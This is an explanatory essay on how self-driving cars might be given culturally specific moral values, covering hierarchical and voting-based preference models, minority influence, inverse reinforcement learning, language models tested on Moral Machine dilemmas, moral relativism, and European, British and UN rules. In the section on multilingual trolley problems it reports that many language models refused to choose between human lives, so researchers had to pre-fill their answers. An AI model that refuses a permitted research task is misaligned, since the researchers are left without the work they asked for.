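A hierarchical model uses data from larger groups to help estimate the values of a small one. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built one for Moral Machine users in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). It first describes the characters by 18 abstract features, so an old woman counts as both female and old. Each user has a moral weight for every feature. The model adds up the weights on each side of a dilemma and converts the difference into the probability that the user chooses a given side, using the same S-shaped formula as Bradley–Terry.

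The hierarchy comes from one further assumption, that each person's weights follow a bell curve around the norm of their group:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is the list of person i's weights and w_g is the group's average. Σ_g describes how much members' weights differ on each feature and which weights tend to vary together. If people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about an infant helps the model estimate that person's weight for pregnant women.

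Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on samples of 4 to 128 people. It learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its accuracy kept improving as the sample grew, but the accuracy of a comparison model that fitted each person's weights without a group norm did not. Eight answers are too few to determine a person's 18 weights, so the hierarchical model also uses the group norm to estimate them.

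The model's predictions also gave some indication of which dilemmas people find hard. Among 1,727 users in the United States, people took longer to decide when the predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%.

Kim and colleagues did not test how well their model handles differences between countries. They illustrated it with 99 people from Denmark and treated everyone sampled for the prediction test as one group. The results support a model in which individuals vary around a norm. Extending it to countries would require another level, in which each country's norm varies around a common average.

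The extra level would work roughly like this. Let x be a country's measured preference, m the average across countries, τ the typical spread between countries and s the standard error of the measurement. The model's estimate is then

m + k · (x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose the age effect averages 0.49 across countries, with a spread of 0.05. In a country with about 100 respondents, the measured effect is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.06. Then k is about 0.41, and the model moves the country's estimate from 0.30 to 0.41. If a country with 400,000 respondents had the same measured effect, its estimate would stay at 0.30 because its standard error is close to zero.

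This is sensible if the small country's result is partly a fluke. But if its people really do care less about age, the model's estimate of their values is wrongly shifted toward those of the rest of the world. Hierarchical models are therefore least accurate for small cultures with unusual values, as are pooled models.

They still give small countries far more influence than pooling does. In this example, the country with about 100 respondents has 41% as much influence on the common average as the largest country. In a pooled model, it would have less than 1/4,000 as much influence as the largest country.

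The bell curve can also mislead. If a country contains two communities with opposite views on age, the estimated norm may be a middle position that few people hold. Wiedeman and colleagues' simulations with skewed weights showed a related weakness.

### Letting everyone's model vote

Kim and colleagues leave open how a car should get from many people's weights to one decision, and suggest a method by some of their collaborators as a natural complement. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose four steps:

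1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences.
3. Combine these into a single summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary to work out how everyone would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to the rankings.

The car would use the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

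The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, about 14 per person, though they say a few dozen each would be suitable. With so few answers, each person's model is imprecise, and the method relies on the errors cancelling out across a very large number of people.

For each person, the program fits a Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. Each outcome has a typical utility, and its utility in any one choice follows a bell curve centred on that value. The summary model has the same form. Different voting rules often produce different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with such a summary, the outcome with the highest typical utility is a winner under all the common rules. The proof covers any rule that treats the outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for moving up in people's rankings.

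Noothigattu and colleagues welcome this because designers don't have to argue about which voting rule to use. It also means that the vote has very little effect. The program already removed any disagreement between people in the third step, when it averaged their weights. When a dilemma arises, the system has one list of utilities and picks the option with the highest, as an ordinary reward model does.

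Averaging scores can give a slightly different result from pooling. In the example with two groups, suppose everyone in a group shares its Bradley–Terry score. Group A's score gap in favour of the young is ln 4, or 1.39, and group B's is −0.41. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 0.41 = 0.67, so the car again spares the young everywhere. This would change if group A's share of the population fell below about 23%, compared with 25% under pooling, because averaging scores gives more influence to a group with lopsided opinions. At a share of 24%, the two methods would produce opposite policies.

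Whether averaging makes sense depends on why people disagree. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), a follow-up to this work, looks for methods that come as close as possible to an "approximate" ground-truth ethical principle. Averaging removes noise if everyone is guessing at the same truth, but if group B holds a different value, averaging removes that value too. The choices alone don't show which explanation is correct.

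### How much say a minority gets

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how averaging affects a minority. They model a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same moral weights. A group's weights form a vector, and only its direction affects which outcomes the group prefers. The angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart agree on half of them.

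The car follows the average arrow, weighted by the size of the groups. Among the dilemmas on which the groups disagree, the share that the minority wins equals the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups. These are the results for several angles:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they agree on | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
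|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 39% | 18% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 33% | 34% | 12% |
| 150° | 17% | 26% | 6% |

When a model averages values across groups, a minority always wins less than its proportionate share, and the shortfall grows as the groups' values move further apart. Cultural minorities with the most distinctive values therefore lose the most.

Averaging gives a minority less than proportional influence, but "tyranny of the majority" describes an ordinary majority vote even better. If everyone voted directly on each dilemma, a group with 60% of the population would win every dispute. Under averaging, the minority can prevail on a dilemma where its preference is strong and the majority's is mild.

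The minority does worse if people answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can exaggerate its views to cancel out the minority's influence. At any stable point, where neither group could do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine website had little reason to exaggerate, but they might if they knew that their answers would program the cars in their city.

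One remedy is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. On average, each group then gets its way in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying. But the car would occasionally follow a view that almost nobody shares. Feffer and colleagues also discuss methods based on medians, which are harder to manipulate than averages. They argue that people with opposing values should deliberate instead of only having their answers combined by a formula.

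The four designs compare as follows, with the last column giving the policy for groups A and B in the original example:

| Design | What it needs | What it loses | Whom the car spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | Choices only | All differences between groups | The young everywhere |
| One model per group | Group labels and many answers from each group | Precision for small groups, and minorities within each group | The young in A, the old in B |
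| Hierarchical model | Group labels and an assumption about how groups vary | Part of what makes small groups unusual | As with separate models, if both groups are large |
| Averaged individual models | Many answers from each person | Most of the minority's say | The young everywhere |

### Learning a group's values by watching it

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from people's behaviour, unlike these designs, which all start from answers to questions. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train one agent on the behaviour of Latino Americans and another on that of White Americans. The study was about making a sacrifice to help someone and did not involve vehicles or crashes.

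The researchers recruited 110 Latino and 190 White adults in the United States to play a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. Each player controls a chef who has 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The chef in the left half of the kitchen is close to the onions, while the chef on the right has to walk much further. The left chef can help by putting an onion on a counter between them, but loses time doing so.

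Participants played on the left in the first round, next to a program that called for help. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers had expected Latino participants to share more, because earlier work describes Latino Americans as more collectivistic.

The two groups overlapped a great deal, with standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) larger than the averages. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Men also shared more than women, and this difference was about twice that between the two ethnic groups.

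Oliveira and colleagues then took 2,958 recordings of what players did after picking up an onion in the first round. Of these, 476 ended with the player sharing the onion. For each ethnic group, they trained a neural network to calculate rewards from 18 numbers describing the scene, such as the chef's position and whether there was an onion on the shared counter. The program adjusted the rewards until an agent that maximised them moved much as the players had.

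To compare the agents, the researchers divided the average reward along a path that ends in sharing by the average reward along a path that ends in cooking. The ratio was higher for the agent trained on data from Latino players. Its reward function also gave a higher value to an onion on the shared counter and to the other chef holding an onion. Both reward functions gave a high value to onions in the pot, which is the goal of the game.

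To test transfer, the researchers changed the kitchen layout in six ways without retraining the agents. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in some layouts and more in others. The agent trained on Latino players had the higher ratio in all six.

This shows that the difference between the two reward functions persists when the layout changes. It is weaker evidence that the agents learned what the two groups value, because the participants played only in the original kitchen, so nobody knows how they would have behaved in the other six. The ratio also compares rewards rather than how often an agent shares.

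Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a cooking game, a player who never shares may not care about the other chef, may not have noticed a call for help, or may be struggling to cook anything at all. Unless the model represents attention and skill separately, it has to treat all three as differences in values.

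Ordinary driving is the obvious source of behavioural data for cars. A program could learn from it how much room drivers in a city leave cyclists, which may well vary between cultures. It would learn much less about crash dilemmas, because a driver with half a second to react may swerve without choosing whom to endanger.

### Language models in the same dilemmas

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text written by people from many countries. Some researchers hope the models have also learned those people's moral preferences and could stand in for survey respondents.

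Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, described up to 50,000 Moral Machine dilemmas in words and asked four models to choose an outcome. Most preferred humans to pets and more lives to fewer, as people do. Both preferences were stronger in GPT-4 than in people. PaLM 2, a Google model, slightly preferred to save the smaller group, and often justified this by claiming that fewer people would die.

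Newer and larger models come closer to human answers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). For each one, he calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people, and measured the distance between the two sets. The distance shrank by about 21% for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

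"People" here means the worldwide average of Moral Machine respondents, who were mostly from Western countries. A model that gets closer to this average could be moving away from some cultures. Takemoto acknowledges that the pattern might look different if he compared the models with particular regions.

Language models also tend to turn moderate preferences into absolute ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the preferences of larger models as exaggerated and almost deterministic. This would erase most of the cultural variation in the Moral Machine, because a model that always spares the young gives the same answer for a country where people spare them in 70% of cases as for one where people do so in 80%.

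Later training can also change a model's answers about cars for reasons unrelated to any culture. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes two versions of GPT-4o, each trained on a small set of examples about simple economic games. One was trained to pursue its own interests, and the other to weigh those interests against a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions approved of cars that save more lives. When asked about buying such a car, the self-interested version became less willing if family members would be at risk, while the Kantian version did not. The original GPT-4o consistently put others first.

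### Does the language of a prompt stand for a culture?

If text in Japanese reflects Japanese values, asking a model in Japanese might bring those values out. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of this kind in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, used Google Translate to cover 107 languages in all, and put the dilemmas to 19 models. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current systems.

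Many models refused to choose between human lives, so the researchers began each answer with a statement that the car should save one of the two groups, and left the model to complete it. They presented each dilemma with the groups in both orders to reduce any effect of order.

The study summarised each model's answers in a language as six percentages, such as how often it saved humans over pets, and compared these with the Moral Machine results for the countries where people speak that language. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 2.45 is the largest possible distance. Only three models scored below 0.6 overall, which is equivalent to a typical difference of about 24 percentage points on each preference.

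The language of the prompt clearly affected the answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose choices were closest to people's overall, the languages formed four clusters. In one cluster, which included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, the model placed more value on animals. In another, which included Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur, it had almost no preference for fit people over less fit ones.

These clusters do not look much like cultures. For example, English, Finnish and Chinese are in the same cluster. The model's answers were also closer to people's in Chinese (0.38) than in English (0.58), although one might expect the opposite from a model built by an American company. Most models matched people about as well in languages with few speakers as in widely spoken ones.

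Some of the variation probably comes from wording. Jin and colleagues rephrased the dilemmas in five ways within each of 14 languages and tested two models on them. In about a quarter of cases, fewer than four of the five versions led to the same answer. Machine translation also changes the wording, so a difference between a model's Hungarian and German answers may come entirely from wording rather than culture.

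Even with perfect translation, languages do not correspond exactly to cultures. The Moral Machine experiment grouped Spain with its European neighbours rather than with Latin America, so no single answer in Spanish can represent both. Jin and colleagues calculated each country's score by averaging the scores of the languages spoken there, weighted by number of speakers. They acknowledge that their translation tool could not distinguish the Spanish of Spain from that of Mexico.

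A low score in Chinese also doesn't show that the model has learned Chinese values, because its answers might be just as close to those of people in Canada. To find out, researchers would have to compare the answers in each language with the human results for every country, and check whether they were closest to the results from countries where that language is spoken. They would also need to show that the match is better than one produced by rewording the question in English.

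A more direct method is to name the country in the prompt. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) asked GPT-4o to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. They used 72 questions from opinion surveys, not crash dilemmas, and scored how similar the answers were to those of real people, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores were 0.66 for the United States and 0.60 for China when the model had to answer with a single number, and rose to 0.71 and 0.68 when it explained its reasoning first.

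The format of the question changed the fit about as much as the country did. When the researchers asked for more natural formats, such as a blog post or a reply at a public meeting, 29% to 40% of the responses took no clear position. A designer who wanted "the Indian answer" to a crash dilemma might get a different answer depending on how they asked for it.

For now, prompting a language model in a country's language or naming the country in the prompt is not a good substitute for asking people who live there. Language models could help researchers find dilemmas worth including in a survey.

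### Is a country label too crude?

Some critics would reject any model that gives Japan one set of weights and France another. People within a country disagree, their values change, and the modeller may have left out the values that matter most. Some of these problems are easier to deal with than others.

Differences between countries account for only a few per cent of the variation in individual choices, so knowing a person's country barely helps a model predict what that person will choose.

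A car needs a policy for a place, not a guess about each person it passes, so a difference between averages can matter even when individuals vary widely. The more serious worry is that a model of one country still pools that country's regions, religions and generations. Fitting a separate model to each country therefore doesn't solve the problem for a minority community within one.

Change over time seems easier to handle, since researchers can repeat a survey. Awad and colleagues published their analysis in 2018, so their survey respondents answered before most of them could have ridden in a driverless taxi. Bravansky and colleagues cite research showing that values can shift considerably, and that people may act on nominally the same value very differently depending on the context. A model fitted once and used in a car for fifteen years would keep applying opinions that its passengers may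 no longer hold.

Oliveira and colleagues hope that agents will keep up by continuing to observe the people around them, but their own experiment suggests that agents may also change the behaviour they learn from. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and half of them played for a few minutes next to a program that gave them onions. Those who had received help shared significantly more in the third round, and the others did not. Similarly, if cars in a city begin to yield to pedestrians, people may step into the road more often, and cars that learn from local behaviour would then be learning partly from behaviour they had caused.

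Values missing from the feature list are the hardest to deal with, because more data cannot reveal them. The theory that inspired Kim and colleagues includes family ties and mutual help among its moral concepts, but all the characters in the Moral Machine are strangers. Its data therefore cannot show whether a culture puts duties to relatives before everything else.

A model can also attribute a choice to a value on its list when the real reason is not on the list. Suppose people in one country spare elderly pedestrians because they assume the elderly cannot jump out of the way. The model would record this as respect for age. It would then protect an old man sitting in a car, even though his ability to jump makes no difference there.

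Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method learns separately what a value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it, so it could represent two groups that share a concern for safety but rank it differently. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. But someone still has to list the values in advance. Interviewing people in each country would be a better way to draw up that list than translating one country's list into other languages.

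Defenders of cultural models can reply that a single default also ignores disagreement, goes out of date and leaves values out. It mostly reflects whichever groups supplied the most data, so it is itself a cultural model. An imperfect model of a group may still serve its members better than a good model of a different group.

Labels can be fairly crude and still be useful when groups lean in opposite directions. In the example with two groups, separate models matched 72% of choices and the pooled model matched 64%. Separate models would still match more choices than the pooled model if fewer than about 18% of cars in each group used the wrong group's model.

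When countries lean in the same direction, the country label adds nothing to the decision and brings a risk of errors from small samples and mislabelled respondents. Most differences between countries in the Moral Machine are in the strength of a shared preference, so cultural models are likely to matter in a limited set of dilemmas where strong preferences conflict.

Researchers could fit a pooled model and a hierarchical model to the same data, then compare how well each predicts the choices of new people in every country, including the small ones. If the hierarchical model predicts no better, designers would have no reason to use country labels. Where it predicts better, researchers could list the dilemmas in which the countries' preferred outcomes differ, with the uncertainty for each country, before anyone decides what to do about them. The public could then debate specific dilemmas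 rather than whether East and West have different values.

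## Whether a vehicle's values should follow local opinion

Suppose researchers had a reliable list of the dilemmas on which two countries prefer different outcomes. Programming cars to follow each country's preference might look like the obvious next step, but the list alone doesn't justify it. People easily run three claims together here:

- *Cultural disagreement*: people in different cultures hold different moral beliefs.
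- *Moral relativism*: what is right differs from one culture to another.
- *Deference*: public rules should follow the beliefs of the people who live under them.

Surveys can support only the claim that cultures disagree. If 70% of people in country A believe a car should spare a company director over a homeless man, and 70% of people in country B believe that status shouldn't count, someone who thinks A's majority is wrong can still accept both figures. Cultural disagreement therefore doesn't entail relativism. It doesn't entail deference to local opinion either, since A's constitution might guarantee the homeless man equal protection, and a judge who knew the survey results could still enforce it.

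People can also defer to local opinion without being relativists. A resident of A who thinks the majority is wrong may still accept its right to make traffic law, much as people pay a tax they consider unfair. And relativism does not always support deference. If most people in B believe they should force equal treatment on their neighbours, relativism implies that overriding local opinion in A is right by B's standards.

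### The relativistic car

Pölzler (2021), in *The Relativistic Car*, examines what relativism would mean for crash rules. He observes that almost everyone in the debate had assumed *universalism*, the view that a single true morality applies to everybody, whatever they believe. He considers a simple version of relativism, in which an action is right in a society if most of its members believe it is right, regardless of any individual's opinion or the society's habits and traditions.

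His main example comes from the Moral Machine. A car's brakes fail, and it must hit either a boy crossing against the signal or an adult crossing with it. A universalist has to justify the choice with an argument that doesn't depend on local opinion, such as a utilitarian or Kantian one, and the car then does roughly the same thing everywhere, within local law. A relativist only has to show what most people in the society believe. A relativist's car would hit the boy where most people think that is right, and the adult where most people think the opposite. Beliefs in the manufacturer's home country would be irrelevant.

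Pölzler argues that relativism should be taken seriously because cultures disagree widely about morality, and if universalism is true, whole cultures must be mistaken. He also cites his own research with a colleague, in which many more participants thought both sides of a moral disagreement can be right than thought only one can.

Neither argument gives much reason to base crash rules on local opinion. Whole societies have been wrong about the causes of disease, so widespread error is not absurd in itself. The argument from disagreement also assumes that the disagreement is deep, whereas countries in the Moral Machine mostly differed in how strongly they held the same preferences. As for the participants' views, a popular belief that morality is relative makes it relative only if we already accept that majorities decide such questions. Pölzler presents both arguments as preliminary and lists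 several objections to them.

He also lists three practical advantages. People may accept self-driving cars sooner if the cars act on local moral beliefs, and faster adoption would prevent accidents. Designers would no longer have to choose between utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and other moral theories, because they could follow survey results instead. It would also avoid what Pölzler calls moral colonialism, in which a few car-making countries, such as the United States, Germany and Japan, impose their values on everyone else.

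Following local opinion might not increase adoption. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people can morally approve of how a car is programmed without wanting to buy it, so a car that follows its buyers' moral beliefs could sell worse than one that ignores them.

Programming a car to follow local opinion also replaces moral uncertainty with uncertainty about what people believe. Designers would have to decide whether a "society" is a cluster of countries or a region such as Bavaria, and whether a bare majority is enough to determine its values. They would need to separate moral beliefs from personal tastes, and considered beliefs from gut reactions, and to repeat the surveys as opinions change.

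Pölzler concludes that relativistic cars seem preferable "on the face of it" in the practical respects he considers, but he does not formally weigh their advantages against their drawbacks, and he does not endorse them. He thinks nobody can be sure whether universalism or relativism is true, and that a relativism with some universal limits may be the most plausible view.

### Objections to relativism and universalism

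If most people in a society believed that cars should always spare white people, simple relativism would make that the right rule there. Pölzler prefers the reply of the philosopher David Wong, that local beliefs determine what is right only within limits set by human nature and the human condition. This rules out the racist rule, but the most important decisions now depend on the universal limits. Designers need to know whether those limits allow a preference for sparing the young, and they cannot learn that from a survey.

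Pölzler also thinks the practical risk is fairly low, because few societies may want strongly racist or sexist algorithms. He cites the finding that respondents in all three Moral Machine clusters favoured women over men, but this shows a preference based on sex in every cluster. He adds that any discriminatory rule that did exist would be widely accepted, and so would not slow the adoption of self-driving cars. The majority may accept such a rule, but the people sacrificed under it would be unlikely to.

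A deeper problem is whose beliefs should count. In the version of relativism that Pölzler examines, moral truth depends on the society of the person judging. A German engineer and a Chinese pedestrian could then disagree about a crash in China, and each could be right by their own society's standards. Relativism doesn't settle which judgement the manufacturer should program. Pölzler chooses the society where the car is driving, because its members are the ones whose lives depend on the program. This is a sensible principle, but he applies it to every country alike, so it is a universal claim about who should decide. The case for a relativistic car therefore depends less on relativism than on this principle of deferring to the local society.

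Universalists have the equally difficult task of deciding what the universal rule should be. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and a manufacturer that chose the wrong theory would repeat the mistake in every country. The charge of moral colonialism is also serious when a few companies write the rules. But it is an objection to imposing a rule, and a universalist can agree that imposing one on an unwilling country is wrong. Pölzler accepts that universalism is compatible with tolerance, though he cites psychological studies in which universalists were less tolerant of people who disagreed with them.

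Universalism also allows more local variation than its critics sometimes suggest. "Drive on the side where other people expect you" is the same rule everywhere, but it puts cars on the left in Japan and on the right in France. Similarly, crossing against a signal may be reckless in a city where everyone waits and normal where nobody does. Two countries could share a moral principle and still treat jaywalkers differently because the facts on their streets differ.

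### A say for the people at risk

The political case for deferring to local opinion is that the people a self-driving car exposes to a risk of death should have a say in its rules. They include pedestrians who never bought such a car or agreed to its rules. Reasonable people disagree about what the rules should be, and no expert has the authority to settle the matter for them. This argument doesn't depend on relativism.

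*Se il volante passa all'intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?*, an opinion piece in the Italian newspaper Giornale di Brescia, makes a similar case. It appeared after Italy's government approved a draft highway code on 13 October 2026. The draft would recognise self-driving cars for the first time and make a human "controller" responsible for the vehicle in traffic. The writer points out that making someone responsible for an accident doesn't settle who may choose the car's principles, and argues for a democratic decision.

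A survey is a poor substitute for such a decision. Visitors to the Moral Machine did not know what their answers would be used for, heard no opposing arguments and could not vote anyone out. Pölzler adds that governments or companies could steer the results by rewording the questions, choosing whom to ask or leaving out unwelcome answers. Frequent updates would make tampering harder to notice. Udo Di Fabio, who led the German ethics commission on self-driving cars, has worried that China might program cars to spare people with high social-credit scores.

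Even an honest vote has limits as a basis for a vehicle's values when the majority wants to give some people's lives less weight. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population, and each crash dilemma involves two people drawn at random, one of whom will die. In 18% of dilemmas, one person belongs to the majority and the other to the minority. With equal treatment, each group suffers half the deaths in these mixed cases, so everyone faces the same risk. If the car always hits the minority member, the total number of deaths stays the same, but the minority's share rises from 10% to 19% and the majority's falls from 90% to 81%. The risk to each member of the majority falls by 10%, while the risk to each member of the minority rises by 90%.

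A majority could easily win a vote for a rule that treats some people's lives as worth less than others'. But the reason for holding a vote is that everyone exposed to the risk deserves an equal say, and such a rule contradicts that reason. People who defend following local opinion on democratic grounds can therefore accept this limit without a theory of universal morality.

Age is a harder case than race or sex. A rule that favours the young could benefit each person early in life and disadvantage them later, whereas a preference by race or sex would favour the same people throughout their lives. Still, people who are already 80 when an age rule takes effect would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited.

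### Filtering public preferences

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021), Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane argue that policymakers should use public attitudes as one input to deliberation, rather than turning the Moral Machine results directly into policy or ignoring them. Policymakers would look for a fit between those attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. They would give public opinion more influence where reasonable people disagree about the ethics, and less where there is an ethical consensus.

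Sparing more lives would probably pass such a filter. Utilitarians favour it, and Foot's account of the tram driver supports it for at least some crashes. The preference for high-status people would probably fail, however popular it was, because it is hard to find a major moral theory that supports it. The theories disagree about age. A young victim loses more years of life, but many people think equal respect forbids comparing lives this way. Local opinion could decide this question, so two countries might have different rules.

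Filtering survey results through ethical theories is better than copying the results directly, since it requires someone to give a reason for each preference. But the outcome depends heavily on which theories the filter includes. With enough theories, at least one will support almost any preference. And if ethicists from a few Western universities choose the theories, the process is again open to the complaint of moral colonialism. People from the country concerned would need to help choose the theories as well as answer the survey.

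### One mandatory setting or a dial

Another option is to let passengers choose. In 2017, the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor described an "ethical knob" that would let passengers set how far the car favours their own lives over other people's. Pölzler's relativism doesn't support this, because on that view an individual's belief cannot make a setting right if most of society disagrees.

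Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue against personal settings in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They expect a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. These invented figures for a passenger's risk of death, in deaths per billion trips, show how it works:

| | Other cars minimise total harm | Other cars protect their own passengers |
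|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises total harm | 2 | 4 |
| Your car protects you | 1 | 3 |

You lower your own risk by choosing the protective setting, whatever the other cars do. But if everyone chooses it, everyone faces a risk of 3, rather than the 2 they would face if everyone chose the harm-minimising setting. A law requiring the harm-minimising setting would therefore be in each passenger's interest, even though their car might sacrifice them.

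The argument is persuasive if people are about equally likely to be pedestrians or passengers. Someone who mostly walks gains more from the mandatory setting than someone who spends hours a day in a car, and the frequent passenger might even be worse off. Such a law could also delay a safer technology, as Bonnefon and colleagues warn.

Gogoll and Müller's argument supports a common rule for reducing harm, but it gives no reason to count a child's death as worse than an adult's. It also leaves open how large an area the rule should cover. Only cars that meet on the road need to follow the same rule, so each country could have its own.

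### What the law allows

Pölzler wrote that driverless cars had been running in Phoenix for more than a year without any law on whether they should hit a boy or an adult if they could not avoid both. European law has since partly addressed this question.

In 2017, the German ethics commission rejected any distinction by personal features, such as age or gender, in unavoidable accidents. Sütfeld and colleagues describe its position on whether the number of victims should matter as inconclusive. Under the commission's ninth rule, victims may not be set off against one another, but programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2021, the German parliament wrote part of the commission's non-binding advice into law, in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. If an autonomous vehicle faces an unavoidable choice between risks to human lives, its accident-avoidance system may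 not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

A year later, the EU adopted almost the same rule in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). In such a case, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". It also may not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it.

In the usual reward function, R = −Σ w · p · h, the moral weight w must not depend on a person's age, sex or status. On the most natural reading, a passenger's weight also must not exceed a pedestrian's. These constraints rule out the age ranking that Evans and colleagues used to illustrate their theory, the ethical knob settings that favor the passenger, and any reward model that has learned from the Moral Machine to prefer saving the young.

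The ban doesn't settle whether a car may hit one person to save five. Crossing against a signal may also fall outside the ban, because it is something a person does and so may not count as a "personal characteristic". The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include that term.

Under the regulation, avoidance strategies should also take road users' vulnerability into account. A program that uses a pedestrian's age to estimate h arguably predicts her injury rather than valuing her life differently, but it can change the car's choice in the same way as a higher w. A regulator would have to decide whether using age this way is allowed.

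The regulation contains Europe's clearest rule on crash dilemmas, but for now it applies to relatively few vehicles. It covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in automated valet parking. Its small-series scheme has allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited numbers possible for valet parking at up to 30 km/h and leaves the ban on weighting unchanged.

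In June 2026 the British government published a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the safety principles it will use to decide which self-driving vehicles to allow on public roads. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* lists ten draft principles. Under them, a vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". None of the ten deals explicitly with choosing between victims. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, officials still have to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version.

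The British draft covers risk to groups, whereas the EU ban covers how the car makes each choice. Suppose self-driving cars cut deaths among older pedestrians from 100 a year to 50, but a rule that always favours the young in crash dilemmas adds one death. Older people are still much safer than before, so a test of group risk might not detect the rule. The EU ban would apply to the rule however rarely the car used it. Conversely, a car with no age weights would comply with the EU ban on weighting but could fail the British test if its sensors often missed children.

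The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Not all of the rules are in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it remains pending until the end of January 2027.

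*A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (March 2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes a related draft global technical regulation under which a system facing an unavoidable collision "shall aim to mitigate its severity". On its own, this clause doesn't help a designer choose between two people who would be hurt equally badly.

### A car that crosses a border

Pölzler imagines a car programmed to follow moral relativism driving from Russia, which he places in the Moral Machine's Western cluster, to China, in the Eastern one. He thinks the car should give less weight to sparing the boy after it crosses the border. But this doesn't follow from his own definition, under which the majority's belief determines what is right. If 80% of people in Russia and 70% in China believe the car should spare the boy, it should spare him in both countries. To give sparing him less weight where the majority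 is smaller, Pölzler would need a further rule for turning percentages into weights.

If vehicles follow local opinion, crossing a border can change whom a car should spare when the majorities in the two countries disagree. Suppose a car must hit either a boy crossing against the signal or an adult crossing legally. In country A, 60% of people would spare the boy, while in country B, 60% would spare the adult. A car from A, carrying a passenger from A, loses its brakes just inside B.

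| Rule for the car | Spared in A | Spared in B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority where the car is | The boy | The adult |
| Follow the majority where the car is registered | The boy | The boy |
| Follow the passenger's own setting | Whoever the passenger prefers | Whoever the passenger prefers |
| Ignore age and legality | Same choice as in B | Same choice as in A |

Using the values of the country where a car is registered is the worst of the national options. In a pile-up in B, the visiting car would steer away from the boy and the local car would steer away from the adult, so together they could kill both. Personal settings can cause the same problem. Following the local majority avoids it, because every car in the same place follows the same rule. It also matches more people's preferences than one rule for both countries would, as do separate models for separate groups.

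But a national majority may not represent the people at risk. If the crossing were in a border town in B where half of the pedestrians came from A, and each group shared its country's views, 60% of the visitors and 40% of the locals would spare the boy, which is an even split. The principle that people at risk should have a say would then give no clear answer, even though B's national survey does. Drawing smaller areas would help, but Pölzler notes that it could leave cars with hundreds or thousands of settings. Pedestrians would have no realistic way of knowing which one applied to them.

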